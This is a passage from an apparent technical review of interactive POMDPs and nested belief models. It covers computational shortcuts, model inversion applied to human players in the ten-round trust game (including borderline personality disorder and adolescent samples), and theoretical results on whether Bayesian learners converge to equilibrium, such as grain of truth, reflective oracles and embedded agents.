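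In the single-agent method, drawing the type once, in step 1, saves a lot of computation. A greedy trustee rarely splits evenly, so simulations with a greedy type rarely reach the part of the tree that follows an even split. The averages there already reflect what the investor would believe, so the program doesn't need to update his belief separately. In the trust game, however, Hula and colleagues calculate beliefs at later points with their counting rule. They must also update the trustee's beliefs during the simulation, because a trustee above level 0 learns about the investor as they play.

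Planning for a level-0 investor, at the bottom of the hierarchy, takes less computation because he believes that the trustee never learns. His best next move therefore depends on how many times each exchange has occurred, but not on the order. Over seven rounds, this reduces 1.8 billion ordered histories to about 888,000 combinations.

With 10,000 simulated paths and a horizon of 2, the program runs about 200 times faster than the grid method used by Ray and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues. This comparison does not show how much of the speedup comes from tree search and how much from the other shortcuts. At a horizon of 9, which covers the whole game, 25,000 paths are enough to get the probabilities of a level-2 investor's first move within about 0.1 of those from a million paths. Hula and colleagues report that calculating the first move takes less than two minutes with up to 25,000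 paths. They also say that a horizon of 7 is twice as fast as 9 and saves 100 seconds, which implies about 200 seconds for a horizon of 9, though that figure may come from a run with more paths.

An error of 0.1 is small enough for simulating typical play, but it matters more when fitting the model to a real player. The investor has only five possible moves, so the true probability of a move might be 0.2, and the program could estimate it at 0.1, half the correct value. The first move is the hardest to estimate because the whole game is still to be played.

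### Cutting the recursion short

Hoang and Low avoid nested beliefs by assuming that the partner sees the state of the world exactly and believes that the agent does too. The partner then needs no beliefs about the state, and its plan is a choice of action for each state. The levels work as in Camerer and colleagues' cognitive hierarchy, starting with a player who expects random moves. Each extra level adds a fixed number of planning problems instead of multiplying the total. This gives a probability for each of the partner's actions in each state, which the agent uses in an ordinary POMDP.

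They tested this method, I-POMDP Lite, against Doshi and Perez's point-based solver in games where one player's gain is the other's loss. Both methods played opponents with noisy observations and opponents who saw the state exactly. The table shows the total reward per match, averaged over 1,000 matches of 40 rounds.

| Method | Rounds planned ahead | Against an opponent with noisy observations | Against an opponent who sees the state | Planning time |
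|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point-based I-POMDP | 2 | 13.33 | −37.88 | 177 seconds |
| I-POMDP Lite | 1 | 15.22 | 15.18 | 0.02 seconds |
| I-POMDP Lite | 10 | 17.43 | 24.67 | 24 seconds |

Hoang and Low attribute part of I-POMDP Lite's advantage to longer planning. But I-POMDP Lite did at least as well with a horizon of one round as the I-POMDP did with two, even against the opponent that the I-POMDP modelled correctly, so the point-based approximation probably also hurt the I-POMDP's performance. The I-POMDP agent lost heavily to the better-informed opponent because its prior included only partners with noisy observations, although the framework also allows for a partner who sees everything.

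In a larger game with 100 states and 20 observations, I-POMDP Lite planned 100 rounds ahead in about six and a half hours, while the point-based solver failed to plan two rounds ahead in twelve hours. Hoang and Low also prove that the agent's loss is at most proportional to its error in predicting the partner, but the constant is too large for the bound to be useful. With three actions, eight observations and a discount factor of 0.95, as in the test above, an error of one percentage point allows a loss of about 550 times the largest payoff in a round, although the agent's total discounted earnings can never exceed 20 times that payoff.

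The assumption removes much of what makes the trust game interesting. An investor could include the trustee's guilt in the state and learn about it from her repayments, but he would assume that she already knew everything about him and that nothing he did could change her opinion. A trustee who planned this way would see no point in coaxing, because she would assume that the investor already knew her type.

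### A thousand partners

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of partners. Sonu, Chen and Doshi (2015), in *Individual Planning in Agent Populations*, study police who send two riot-control troops to any of three protest sites. If each of 1,000 protesters has four possible actions, the number of joint actions has more than 600 digits. But the police only need to know how many peaceful and how many disruptive protesters take each action, not which individuals do. There are about 168 million ways to divide 1,000 protesters of one kind among four actions. The number falls further because what happens at one site often depends only on how many people go there.

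These savings do not reduce accuracy when the problem has this structure. With five protesters and a horizon of three rounds, Sonu and colleagues cut the planning time from 2,480 seconds to 18 and got a plan of the same value. By also sampling observations, they planned for more than 1,000 protesters in about 4.5 hours, or about seven hours with a horizon of four. The best earlier method they knew of handled five agents. Their method assumes that the protesters' models are independent given the state of the protests, so it cannot directly represent a group that has agreed on a plan. It also does not help an investor with a single trustee, because the investor needs to know that trustee's individual character.

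### When the model itself is unknown

All these methods require someone to specify the transition and observation probabilities in advance. In *Bayes-Adaptive Interactive POMDPs* (2012), Ng, Boakye and colleagues let the agent learn them during play. They extend the particle filter so that each particle also stores counts of how often each transition and observation has occurred. An investor who did not know how a hidden multiplier varied would need a method like this. Ng and colleagues report that a learning agent earned more than one that started with the same model and never updated it. But the counts make the problem much larger. By their formula, a tiger game with two states and six observations can have up to 36 million combinations of states and counts after ten rounds.

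Han and Gmytrasiewicz's *IPOMDP-Net* (2019) builds the I-POMDP belief update and a simple planner into a neural network, which learns the model's probabilities and rewards by trial and error. Training takes a lot of computation, but the trained network can then plan in new environments of the same kind. The planner, QMDP, chooses actions as if all uncertainty would disappear after the next step. It therefore assigns no value to acting to gain information, so an investor who planned this way would never risk money just to find out what a trustee is like.

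In the tiger game, each extra round of planning multiplies the work by 18, so a computer a thousand times faster could plan only two or three rounds further. For a general I-POMDP, the results above suggest a practical limit of a few dozen states and a handful of rounds. A ten-round trust game is manageable because both players see every move and the trustee has only three possible types.

Language models can also be used to construct the model for planning. *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation* (2025) uses one to propose a single-agent POMDP in the form of a program. Its planner replaces random outcomes with a deterministic approximation to keep larger problems manageable. A language model could propose partner models in the same way. After a few rounds, it might propose a trustee who repays until round eight and then keeps everything. A particle filter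 could weigh this proposal against the others, including types that earlier sampling had lost. Using such a program would take little computation because it specifies the trustee's actions directly, so the investor would not have to solve the trustee's planning problem. The program would be less useful for predicting how the trustee would respond to a move she had never faced, since it contains neither her aims nor her beliefs.

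## What the models find in human players

To learn about a real player, researchers run the model in reverse. They look for the settings, such as level, guilt and planning horizon, under which that player's moves would have been most probable. This is model inversion. Ray and colleagues compute the probability of a whole game by multiplying the probabilities of the single moves:

P(a₁, …, a₁₀ | s) = P(a₁ | s) · P(a₂ | h₂, s) · … · P(a₁₀ | h₁₀, s)

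Here s is one combination of settings, a₁ to a₁₀ are the player's moves, and h₂ to h₁₀ are the histories of what both players had done before moves 2 to 10. For every s, the program calculates what a player with those settings would believe at each move, how he would value each option, and the probability under the softmax rule that he would choose what the real player chose. The estimate is the combination for which the product of these probabilities is highest.

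Suppose an investor sends all 20 units in each of the last four rounds, and the trustee splits evenly three times and then keeps everything in round ten. Using the probabilities from the earlier one-round example, a guilty level-0 trustee would do this with probability 0.93³ × 0.00004, or about 0.00003, and a pragmatic one with probability 0.07³ × 0.52, or about 0.0002. A trustee choosing at random among the five returns would do it with probability 0.0016, which is higher than both, so neither type explains the play well. A pragmatic level-1 trustee who plans ahead explains it much better, because she has a reason to repay until the last round. The search therefore has to cover levels and planning horizons as well as guilt.

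Researchers usually report the fit as a negative log-likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the product of the probabilities the model gave to the player's actual moves. Lower scores are better, and random choice among five options over ten rounds scores 16.1. A score of 11.7 means the model typically gave the player's actual move a probability of 31%, compared with 20% for random choice.

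### The players

Many of the games come from experiments by Brooks King-Casas and colleagues, who scanned players' brains during the ten-round game. Their first study, *Getting to know you* (2005), looked at how reputation and trust develop between two players. According to Xiang and colleagues, these experiments found that players change their behaviour when a partner departs from neutral, tit-for-tat-like reciprocity, for example by cooperating less after the player has cooperated more. Such departures are also detectable in the brain scans.

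The second study, *The rupture and repair of cooperation in borderline personality disorder* (2008), concerned a psychiatric condition marked by unstable relationships and sudden breaks in trust. Healthy investors played with 55 trustees who had the disorder and 38 healthy trustees of similar age, gender, IQ and socio-economic status. In the second half of the game, investors sent considerably less to the patients. King-Casas and colleagues concluded that many patients did not treat a falling investment as a warning, whereas healthy trustees tended to coax the investor back into cooperating. In the brain scans, the patients' anterior insula, a region of the cortex, did not respond to low investments.

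### Levels of reasoning, or willingness to invest?

Ray and colleagues classed 48% of trustees as cooperative in 48 pairs of students who never met, but only 30% in 54 pairs who met before playing. Investors in the first group got back 120% of what they sent, and those in the second got back 109%. The researchers call this a strong correlation between cooperative trustees and investors' returns, but two groups are too few to establish one. They also model every investor as purely selfish, so they have to explain an investor's generosity as strategy.

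Xiang and colleagues added the 93 pairs from the borderline study, which brought the total to 195. They classed 102 investors as level 0, 49 as level 1 and 44 as level 2. Level-0 investors made low investments throughout, while the others started high. Level-2 investors reduced their investments towards the end, as a player who foresees the last round would. Level-1 and level-2 investors earned significantly more than level-0 investors, with no significant difference between the two higher levels.

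"Level 0" here probably does not mean shallow reasoning. Hula and colleagues re-examined the model in 2015, including its assumption that level-0 investors do not learn. They found that if these investors did learn, the model would fit human investors worse than random choice at the choice precision Xiang and colleagues had used. The category may therefore include people who thought carefully about the trustee but did not want to risk their money.

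The brain scans provide a separate check because Xiang and colleagues did not use them to assign levels. For each round, the researchers calculated two kinds of surprise. The first is the gap between what the trustee returned and what the investor expected. The second is the gap between what the investor sent and what he thought the trustee expected.

In level-0 investors, the striatum, a region that responds to unexpected rewards, was more active when the first gap was high than when it was low. In level-2 investors, it was more active when the second gap was high. The right temporoparietal junction, which other research links to reasoning about beliefs, also responded more strongly to the first gap in level-2 investors than in level-0 investors.

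The level-2 result is more interesting because the second gap exists only for an investor with a view of what the trustee expects. In the model, level-0 investors' beliefs never change, so the first gap depends only on how much the trustee returned for a given investment. The level-0 result may therefore reflect only the striatum's response to a good or bad return, which doesn't require the investor to have any model of the trustee.

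Xiang and colleagues also found that investors facing patients had much lower levels of reasoning than investors facing anonymous healthy trustees, and suggested that the trustee's behaviour lowers the investor's depth of reasoning. But the investors in the anonymous group were students from Caltech and Baylor College of Medicine, whereas Xiang and colleagues recruited the patients' investors to match the patients' socio-economic status. Investors who played the 38 healthy trustees of similar status also had low levels. Part of the difference may therefore have existed before the game began.

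In 2015, Hula and colleagues fitted the same pairs again with their tree-search method. The average score, where lower is better, barely changed for investors, from 11.98 to 11.7. For trustees it improved from 15.6, which was not significantly better than random choice, to 11.7. Longer horizons cannot be the whole reason, because a version that fixed the horizon at 2 also did significantly better than chance for trustees. The new fits also used a choice precision of 1/3 instead of 1, and the older value probably overstated how consistently trustees chose.

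After fitting the trustees properly, Hula and colleagues could compare the trustees' guilt, which was significantly lower in the patients. They also found shorter planning horizons in investors who faced patients or healthy trustees of low socio-economic status. Investors who had met their trustee had lower levels than the anonymous group, but their horizons were not significantly shorter. Hula and colleagues suggest that people who have just met a partner worry less about deception and still play steadily, while an erratic trustee prevents the investor from carrying out a plan.

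### Risk aversion and irritation

The 2015 model still missed important features of play. When Hula and colleagues used it to simulate the 93 pairs from the borderline study, it overestimated investments in the patients by about 40%. It also missed sudden drops in investment. In one pair, the investor sent nothing in rounds four and seven, after the trustee made poor returns in rounds three and six, but the fitted model produced these drops in only 11% and 13.5% of simulated runs.

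The first addition to the model in 2018 was a form of social risk aversion. If the investor sends x and gets back y, the round is worth ω(20 − x) + y to him, before any deduction for guilt. When ω is above 1, he values a unit he keeps more than a unit the trustee returns. A selfish investor gains from sending a unit only if the trustee returns more than ω units for it. An even split of a full investment returns 1.5 units for each unit sent, so a selfish investor with ω = 1.6 would lose by investing even if he were certain of an even split.

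The second addition, irritation, lets a partner's behaviour change how a player chooses:

P(a) = (1 − v) · P_calm(a) + v · P_irritated(a)

The weight v starts at 0. It rises by ζ, an amount specific to each player, whenever the partner's move falls short of what the player expected, and falls by ζ whenever the move exceeds it. An irritated player feels no guilt, considers only the current round and ignores what he has learned about his partner. With ζ = 0.5, two disappointments in a row make him fully irritated.

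This drops Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi's assumption that one agent's actions cannot directly change another agent's model. Players may also infer how irritable their partner is, but they do not foresee their own irritation.

Hula and colleagues simulated how cooperation depends on whether a trustee considers that her partner may be irritable. They made the trustee return too little in round two to an investor with irritability ζ = 0.5, who retaliated in round three. A trustee who knew that investors can be irritable raised her estimate of the probability that he was irritable from 0.50 to 0.58, and in round four she returned more than he expected. Cooperation recovered and lasted almost to the end. A trustee who had practically ruled out irritation did not make amends. The investor became fully irritated, investments stayed low, and both players earned far less than they could have.

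With both additions, the model reproduced the drops to zero in the example pair in half of its runs, and its average investments no longer differed significantly from the real ones. The overall scores for investors also improved:

| Model | Negative log-likelihood | Typical probability of the actual move | Score with the small-sample penalty | Score with the usual penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.1 | 20% | 32.2 | 32.2 |
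| 2015 model, adapted | 12.94 | 27% | 27.3 | 32.8 |
| With risk aversion | 9.68 | 38% | 21.7 | 30.9 |
| With risk aversion and irritation | 8.41 | 43% | 20.1 | 32.9 |

A model with more parameters almost always fits better, so Hula and colleagues compare models by the Bayesian information criterion, which doubles the negative log-likelihood and adds a penalty for each parameter. They use a version for small samples, with a penalty of about 0.46 per parameter. The usual penalty is the natural logarithm of the number of observations, which is 2.3 for ten choices. The last column applies this usual penalty to three, five and seven parameters, the numbers that the reported scores imply.

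Under the usual penalty for extra parameters, risk aversion is still worth adding but irritation is not, and the full model scores slightly worse than random choice. Irritation also slightly worsens the score for trustees, from 30.5 to 31.1. Both penalties are crude for ten choices, and an average can hide a few players for whom irritation matters a lot. Still, the case for irritation rests more on its ability to reproduce sudden breaks in cooperation than on the overall fit. The number of parameters rises from three to five when risk aversion is added, which suggests that Hula and colleagues freed the choice precision at the same time. If so, risk aversion does not account for all of that improvement.

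The new parameters offer a different explanation for the borderline results. Hula and colleagues call a trustee "perilous" if she has no guilt or does not consider that the investor might be irritable. By this definition, 60% of the patients and 29% of the matched controls were perilous. Once trustees were sorted this way, patients and controls no longer differed significantly in average play. This suggests that the broken cooperation comes from a subgroup of patients and from similar people who have no diagnosis. However, the category needs to be tested on new patients, because Hula and colleagues built it from the two traits on which the groups had already differed in the same data, each with a p-value of 0.03 before correction for multiple comparisons.

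### Trust from 14 to 25

*Multi-Round Trust Game Quantifies Inter-Individual Differences in Social Exchange* (Hula, Moutoussis and colleagues, 2021) fitted the seven-parameter model to 784 people aged 14 to 25 from London and Cambridge. All played as investors, and the trustee was a computer program that they believed was another participant. The program imitated healthy adults by matching the current situation to a database of recorded games.

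Older participants invested more because, under the model, they were less risk-averse. Age was not reliably related to level, horizon or irritability. Estimated risk aversion was also lower in people with higher IQ scores and in men. Men earned 228 units on average, and women earned 216. Risk aversion tended to be higher in people from poorer neighbourhoods, though this relationship was weaker at the poorest end.

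The seven parameters together accounted for 69% of the variation in total investment, and risk aversion (ω) alone accounted for 49%. These figures are less impressive than they sound because ω and investment were bound to be closely related. The program chose each player's ω to match that player's investments, and ω directly sets how much the player wants to keep.

*Self-reported childhood family adversity is linked to an attenuated gain of trust* supports the age trend with a follow-up of 570 participants who played again about a year and a half later. The group's trust increased, and falling social risk aversion again best explained the increase. Participants who reported more childhood family adversity gained less trust. Unconditional trust in the game also predicted the quality of later relationships.

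It is less clear that "risk aversion" is the right name for ω. In the 2015 and 2018 models, every investor starts by considering the three guilt types equally likely. A 14-year-old who expects strangers to keep the money would invest little, and because the model fixes his prior, the fit would probably give him a high ω. The lending experiments suggest that people do bring their own priors to such games. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking investors before the first round how much they expect back. A pessimist would predict a low return, while a risk-averse investor might predict a good one and still keep his money.

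### How much ten rounds can reveal

Researchers test an inversion method by simulating players with known settings, fitting the model to their moves and checking whether it recovers those settings. Ray and colleagues did this with 450 simulated pairs. The method usually distinguished cooperative from uncooperative trustees, even when the trustees' guilt differed from the two values the method assumed, but it tended to overestimate the trustee's level. It classed most uncooperative level-1 trustees as level 2, though uncooperative trustees at these two levels behave identically in the model.

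In 2015, Hula and colleagues fitted 2,025 simulated games without the redundant levels. They recovered guilt very reliably and overestimated the trustee's level only slightly. Their most serious error was in the investor's horizon. When the trustee's horizon was 2, they often mistook an investor's horizon of 7 for 2, because investors with those two horizons play almost alike with such an impulsive trustee.

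This error could produce the group difference in the real data, where investors facing patients seemed to plan less far ahead. Hula and colleagues point out that the estimate may still be right, because investors might stop planning once they notice that their trustee is impulsive. To tell which explanation is correct, researchers would need to see the same investor play a steady trustee as well.

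The seven-parameter model allows 28,800 combinations of settings for each investor, who makes only ten choices. Hula and colleagues admit that this is uncomfortable, but report that the parameters are generally recoverable. Their measure of recovery is lenient, because it also counts an estimate as correct if it is next to the true value. Guilt and level each have only three possible values, so when the true value is the middle one, any estimate counts as correct.

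Even by this measure, some parameters are hard to recover. Irritable players often look calm because nothing in their game provokes them. It is also hard to tell whether an investor allows for the trustee's irritability, and the method tends to overestimate the investor's choice precision. In the 2021 study, recovery of risk aversion was good, and most estimates that missed were off by a single step.

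Several findings about the other parameters changed between two versions of the study of young people. In an earlier draft, Hula, Moutoussis and colleagues reported that higher IQ went with a lower level of reasoning, that poverty went with longer planning, and that older participants worried less about irritable partners. None of these findings appears in the published version, although it covers the same 784 people. The correlation between level of reasoning and planning horizon fell from 0.23 to zero. The findings on risk aversion appear in both versions, so they deserve more confidence than any claim about young people's level of reasoning or planning horizon.

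### Why trustees repay

Economists call the "guilt" in these models inequity aversion, and use "guilt aversion" for a dislike of disappointing what the other person expects. A trustee might also follow a simple rule of reciprocity, such as returning half of whatever she receives. After a full investment, inequity aversion and the simple rule both lead her to return 30, but they diverge when the investor sends less:

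| Investment | Trustee receives | Return that leaves both with the same | Half of what she received |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 30 | 10 | 15 |
| 15 | 45 | 20 | 22.5 |
| 20 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

Small investments therefore help to distinguish the two, but the fitted models do not include the simple rule, which could distort their estimates. A trustee who always returns half sends back 15 on an investment of 10. With the 2015 settings, a guilty level-0 trustee would do that only 13% of the time. The best fit may then be a level-1 trustee who is coaxing the investor, even though the real trustee is only following a rule.

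Guilt aversion is harder to separate from the others because it depends on what the trustee thinks the investor expects. After she returns half for several rounds, he probably expects half again, and she probably knows this. A wish not to disappoint him then leads to the same return as the simple rule. To tell them apart, an experimenter would have to change the investor's expectations without changing the money, for example by telling him what earlier trustees returned and letting the trustee know what he heard.

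Repayment in the last round is some evidence that a trustee is not merely calculating, but it is hard to tell from the amount she returns which of the three motives she has, especially if the investor has sent everything.

### Do nested models beat simpler rules?

The evidence that people reason about each other's beliefs would be stronger if nested models predicted their moves better than simple rules do. Xiang and colleagues tested one alternative, a reinforcement-learning model in which players dislike inequality and learn from past rewards which moves to make. In the best-fitting version, players learned nothing and were equally likely to make any move. The nested model fitted much better, but this shows only that it predicted moves better than chance.

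Chance is also an easy standard to beat, because people have habits. Suppose an investor sends 10 units in six rounds and 15 in four. A rule that ignores the trustee and gives these two investments probabilities of 60% and 40% scores 6.7 on his ten moves, better than the full seven-parameter model's average of 8.4 for investors. The comparison favours the habit rule, which takes its probabilities from the same moves it is scored on. But the nested models have the same advantage, because Ray, Xiang, Hula and their colleagues all chose each player's settings using the same ten rounds on which they measured the fit.

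A fairer test would fit every model to part of a player's record and score its predictions of the rest. Researchers could fit the first seven rounds and predict the last three, or fit a player's game with one partner and predict their game with another. The comparison should include models of fixed habits, such as returning half, or investing more after a good return and less after a poor one.

The last three rounds would be especially informative. After a long run of good returns, an investor who reacts only to the previous round would keep sending large amounts, while a level-2 investor who plans ahead would start sending less before the trustee had done anything wrong.

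## Whether belief updating converges on the partner's real strategy

An investor who updates by Bayes' rule can believe only in the types of trustee his prior includes. The models fitted to human players include only a few types, and a real trustee may behave like none of them. Game theorists have worked out what a prior must contain for the investor to eventually predict his partner correctly, but this condition is hard to meet when both players are learning about each other.

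### The grain of truth

Kalai and Lehrer proved the main positive result in 1993, for players who repeat the same one-round game forever and see each other's moves. Each player knows his own payoffs and chooses the plan with the highest expected discounted payoff, given his beliefs about his partner's strategy. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) that the player does not need to know his partner's payoffs, because he does not assume that she plays well.

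A player's prior needs a grain of truth, meaning that it gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategy his partner actually follows. If this holds for every player, their predictions of future play become accurate. With probability one, from some point on they also play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium, where nobody could gain more than a small amount by changing only their own plan.

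The investor's predictions improve because Bayes' rule limits his total error. If he gives the trustee's true strategy a prior probability of w, he gives any record of play at least w times its true probability. The ratio of the true probability to his therefore never exceeds 1/w. Each round in which his forecast is wrong tends to raise that ratio, so his errors must shrink toward zero for the ratio to stay within its limit.

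Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, cite a bound on the total error that is proportional to log(1/w). For a trustee who either repays or keeps the money, a standard inequality gives

Σ E[(qₜ − pₜ)²] ≤ ½ · ln(1/w)

where pₜ is the true chance of repayment in round t, qₜ is the investor's forecast, and the sum covers every round he invests. If w is 1%, the right-hand side is 2.3, so his forecast misses by ten percentage points or more in at most 230 rounds on average. With three equally likely types, one of them correct, the limit is 55 rounds. That still permits an error of 23 points in every round of a ten-round game, so the bound promises little about the trust games played in laboratories.

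Accurate forecasts lead to equilibrium because each player chooses the best reply to what he expects his partner to do. Once his expectations are nearly right, his plan is nearly the best reply to what his partner actually does.

The prior does not have to contain the partner's exact strategy. The theorem needs only absolute continuity, which means that any event with positive probability in real play, including events that depend on infinitely many rounds, must also have positive probability under the player's beliefs. For example, an investor might consider only a reliable trustee, who repays 90% of the time, and an opportunist, who repays 30% of the time. A trustee who repays with probability 60% in round one and 90% afterwards still meets the condition, although the investor never considered that strategy.

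A trustee who repays 60% of the time for ever does not meet this condition. The softmax rule keeps the belief update from failing outright, because both types give every finite record some probability, but neither type could repay 60% of the time in the long run. If the investor kept investing, he would become and remain almost certain that she was the opportunist, because the opportunist's 30% repayment rate fits her record better than the other type's 90%. In Ray and colleagues' small trust game, he would then prefer the safe 20, although investing with her is worth 21.

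### What the investor never finds out

Even with a grain of truth, a player learns only about situations that arise. Suppose the trustee is reliable, so that investing is worth 24 a round. Suppose also that the investor starts with even odds between the two types and looks only one round ahead. A single failure to repay in either of the first two rounds then makes him stop investing for good.

There is a 19% chance that the investor stops investing with a reliable trustee in this way, and he then misses out on four units a round forever. A more patient investor would test her for longer, but as long as he discounts the future, a bad enough run would convince him that another test was not worth its cost.

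This outcome is consistent with Kalai and Lehrer's theorem, which guarantees that the players' moves look like those of an equilibrium, but not that their actual strategies form one. The investor gave the true type a probability of 50% at the start, and after he stops investing, his predictions that each player will get 20 a round are always correct. Their play also matches a Nash equilibrium in which the trustee would keep any money she received. Refusing to invest is his best reply to such a trustee, and her plan doesn't reduce her payoff because she never has to carry it out. The real trustee has a different plan, and refusing is a poor reply to it.

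In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) regard this limit as unavoidable for agents that start out not knowing their environment, because they cannot learn about parts of it they never interact with.

### Two agents who each look one level down

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem does not settle whether I-POMDP agents reach an equilibrium, because it requires absolute continuity, which is hard to guarantee when nesting is finite. The small trust game with two level-1 agents can illustrate this difficulty. Levels are defined as in Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, where a level-0 agent treats its partner as noise.

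The trustee is selfish and patient. She believes the investor is a level-0 agent who thinks she repays at random with a fixed but unknown probability, and who invests as long as she has repaid at least as often as she has kept the money. Her best plan against such an investor is to repay in odd rounds and keep the money in even ones. This earns her an average of 27.5 a round, compared with 25 for always repaying.

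The investor assumes that the trustee is a level-0 agent too, with no reason to win his trust. He therefore considers only two possibilities, an honest trustee who repays 95% of the time and a selfish one who repays 5% of the time, by mistake. He starts by treating them as equally likely.

| Round | His belief that she is honest | His forecast of repayment | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Repays |
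| 2 | 95% | 90.5% | Keeps the money |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | Repays |
| 4 | 95% | 90.5% | Keeps the money |

The pattern never changes, because each betrayal exactly cancels the evidence from the repayment before it. The investor's confidence in the trustee always peaks just before she keeps the money. He continues to invest because he always expects investing to earn him at least 20, but he earns an average of 20, the same as if he had never invested.

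The trustee also wrongly thinks the investor is estimating a single probability, when he is weighing two types against each other. She still predicts all his moves correctly, because both kinds of investor happen to act the same way here. A model that leaves out the real partner can therefore satisfy absolute continuity, but only by coincidence.

Adding a level to the investor's reasoning would help him but make the trustee's forecasts wrong. A level-2 investor who recognised the trustee's plan would invest in round one, collect his 25 and then play safe in every later round. In any pair of finitely nested agents, at least one faces a partner at its own level or above. That agent's intentional models cover only lower levels, so they don't include its partner.

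An I-POMDP prior can also include subintentional models. An agent could in principle spread its prior over all the computable ones to cover every computable partner. Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI similarly gives a positive prior probability to every environment in a class that includes all computable ones, and plans optimally. But Meulemans and colleagues explain that AIXI's own behaviour is too hard to compute to belong to that class. Two AIXI agents are therefore missing from each other's priors, just like the two level-1 agents.

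### Why a richer prior does not settle it

Adding a missing strategy to one player's prior may leave another strategy missing from the other's, as Meulemans and colleagues describe. If the second player adds the first player's strategy to her prior, her beliefs change, and so may her best reply. Her new strategy may be missing from his prior. If he adds it, his best reply may change too, and so on. To avoid this, the players need a set of strategies that already contains the best replies to every reasonable belief about that set. Finding a large set of this kind is known as the grain of truth problem.

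Kalai and Lehrer give an example of a small set of this kind. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, each player believes the other will cooperate until some round t, or until someone defects, and then defect for ever. Whatever probabilities a player gives to the values of t, including the possibility that t never comes, the best reply is another strategy of the same form. Two such players either cooperate for ever or both defect for ever from some round on.

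Leike and colleagues point out that the set loses this property when it also includes tit-for-tat, the strategy Kreps and colleagues used to explain cooperation. It may then be worth cooperating after the partner has defected, to find out whether she will cooperate again in return, but no strategy in the enlarged set does that.

The economist John Nachbar proved a more general obstacle in papers of 1997 and 2005. As Wyeth and colleagues state it, no set of strategies can have all four of these properties in certain repeated games:

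- Each player learns to predict the other.
- The set stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping the names of two actions.
- For every strategy in the set that randomises, the set contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the first gives more than some minimum probability.
- Each player always has a nearly best reply within the set.

Matching pennies shows where the conflict comes from. Two players each show one side of a coin, and the first player wins if the sides match, while the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player follows a deterministic best reply to his beliefs. The second property suggests that the set should also contain an opponent who works out his move each round and shows the other side. If he learned to predict her moves, a best reply would match them and win. But she always shows the side he does not, so either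 he fails to learn to predict her or his strategy was not a best reply.

Nachbar's result applies only if no action is always at least as good as the others in a single round. It therefore does not cover the small trust game with a selfish trustee, who never does worse in a single round by keeping the money. It does not cover the prisoner's dilemma for the same reason, so Kalai and Lehrer's example does not conflict with Nachbar's result.

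In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young found a different difficulty by changing the players' payoffs by small random amounts. A rational player randomises only if two actions are worth exactly the same to him, and after these changes the probability of a tie is zero. In matching pennies, both players therefore stop randomising. If they learned to predict each other, each would want to exploit the other's next move, and they cannot both succeed. Foster and Young proved that with probability one such players neither learn to predict each other nor reach a Nash equilibrium. The late rounds of the ten-round reputation equilibrium may have a similar problem, because they depend on investors and trustees being exactly indifferent between actions.

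### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues avoid these obstacles with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. A typical question is whether program T will output 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle may answer at random when p is exactly the right probability. This prevents a paradox when T is written to check which output it is more likely to produce and then produce the other. In this case the oracle answers yes half the time, so T produces each output half the time, and neither answer is false.

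An agent with access to the oracle can choose between two actions, α and β, as follows:

1. It works out the long-run value of each action, V(α) and V(β), on a scale from 0 to 1. It asks the oracle about its partner's program instead of running that program, which might in turn try to run the agent's own.
2. It writes a program that outputs 1 with probability ½ · (V(α) − V(β) + 1). This is above one half exactly when α is better.
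3. It asks the oracle whether the probability is above one half, and takes α if the answer is yes and β if it is no. When the two actions are equally good, the oracle may answer at random.

The procedure is a program with access to the oracle, so the set of all such programs contains every computable strategy as well as the best replies of agents whose priors cover the set. Nachbar's theorem does not apply because some programs in the set randomise in a way that no deterministic program in the set can imitate. Foster and Young's argument fails because the set is too small to allow arbitrary changes to the payoffs, and because the oracle can make two actions exactly equal in value.

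Leike and colleagues wrote in 2016 that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem then followed immediately for players who know the game. In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, found that the earlier paper had not constructed the set of strategies the theorem needs. They constructed it and proved that Bayesian players who share an oracle, and whose beliefs cover the whole set, converge to near-equilibrium play in any computable repeated game.

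If players must also learn the rules of the game, a grain of truth is no longer enough. Leike and colleagues give an example in which two Bayesian players play matching pennies without knowing it. One repeats heads, heads, tails, and the other always shows heads. The second player wins only a third of the time, though it could win every round by showing the opposite of what the first player shows. Both priors include the truth, and both players act rationally given their beliefs. But each believes that departing from its routine would probably bring zero reward for ever, so neither experiments.

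Players can avoid this trap with Thompson sampling. The player draws one hypothesis at random, with probabilities given by his current beliefs, acts as if it were true for a while, and then draws again. An investor whose belief in a reliable trustee had fallen to 12.5% would still act on it about one time in eight, so he would keep collecting evidence. He expects each test to cost him 1.25 units in the round, which a strictly Bayesian investor may judge too expensive. Leike and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling over the oracle programs, the probability that each is playing a nearly best reply approaches one.

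None of this gives a usable program. Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. Their program guesses the answers to more and more questions with increasing precision, checks them for contradictions and backtracks when it finds one. But nobody can tell when a guess has settled, so an agent that had to act by a deadline could not know how far to trust it.

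The players must also share an oracle. When several sets of mutually consistent beliefs are possible, the oracle picks one for everybody, much as Harsanyi's common prior gives all players the same starting point. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for people in general. They speculate that it might suit members of a common culture, or parts of a single mind.

### Agents that also predict themselves

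Meulemans and colleagues change what the agent predicts. An ordinary Bayesian agent has beliefs about its environment and treats its own choices as something separate. Their "embedded" agent has beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself, and predicts its own actions along with everything else. After taking action a with history h, it revises the probability of each universe λ by

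w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

where λ(a | h) is the probability of that action in universe λ and ρ(a | h) is its average over all the universes the agent considers. The agent's own move is therefore evidence about which universe it is in, and so about any partner who reasons the way it does.

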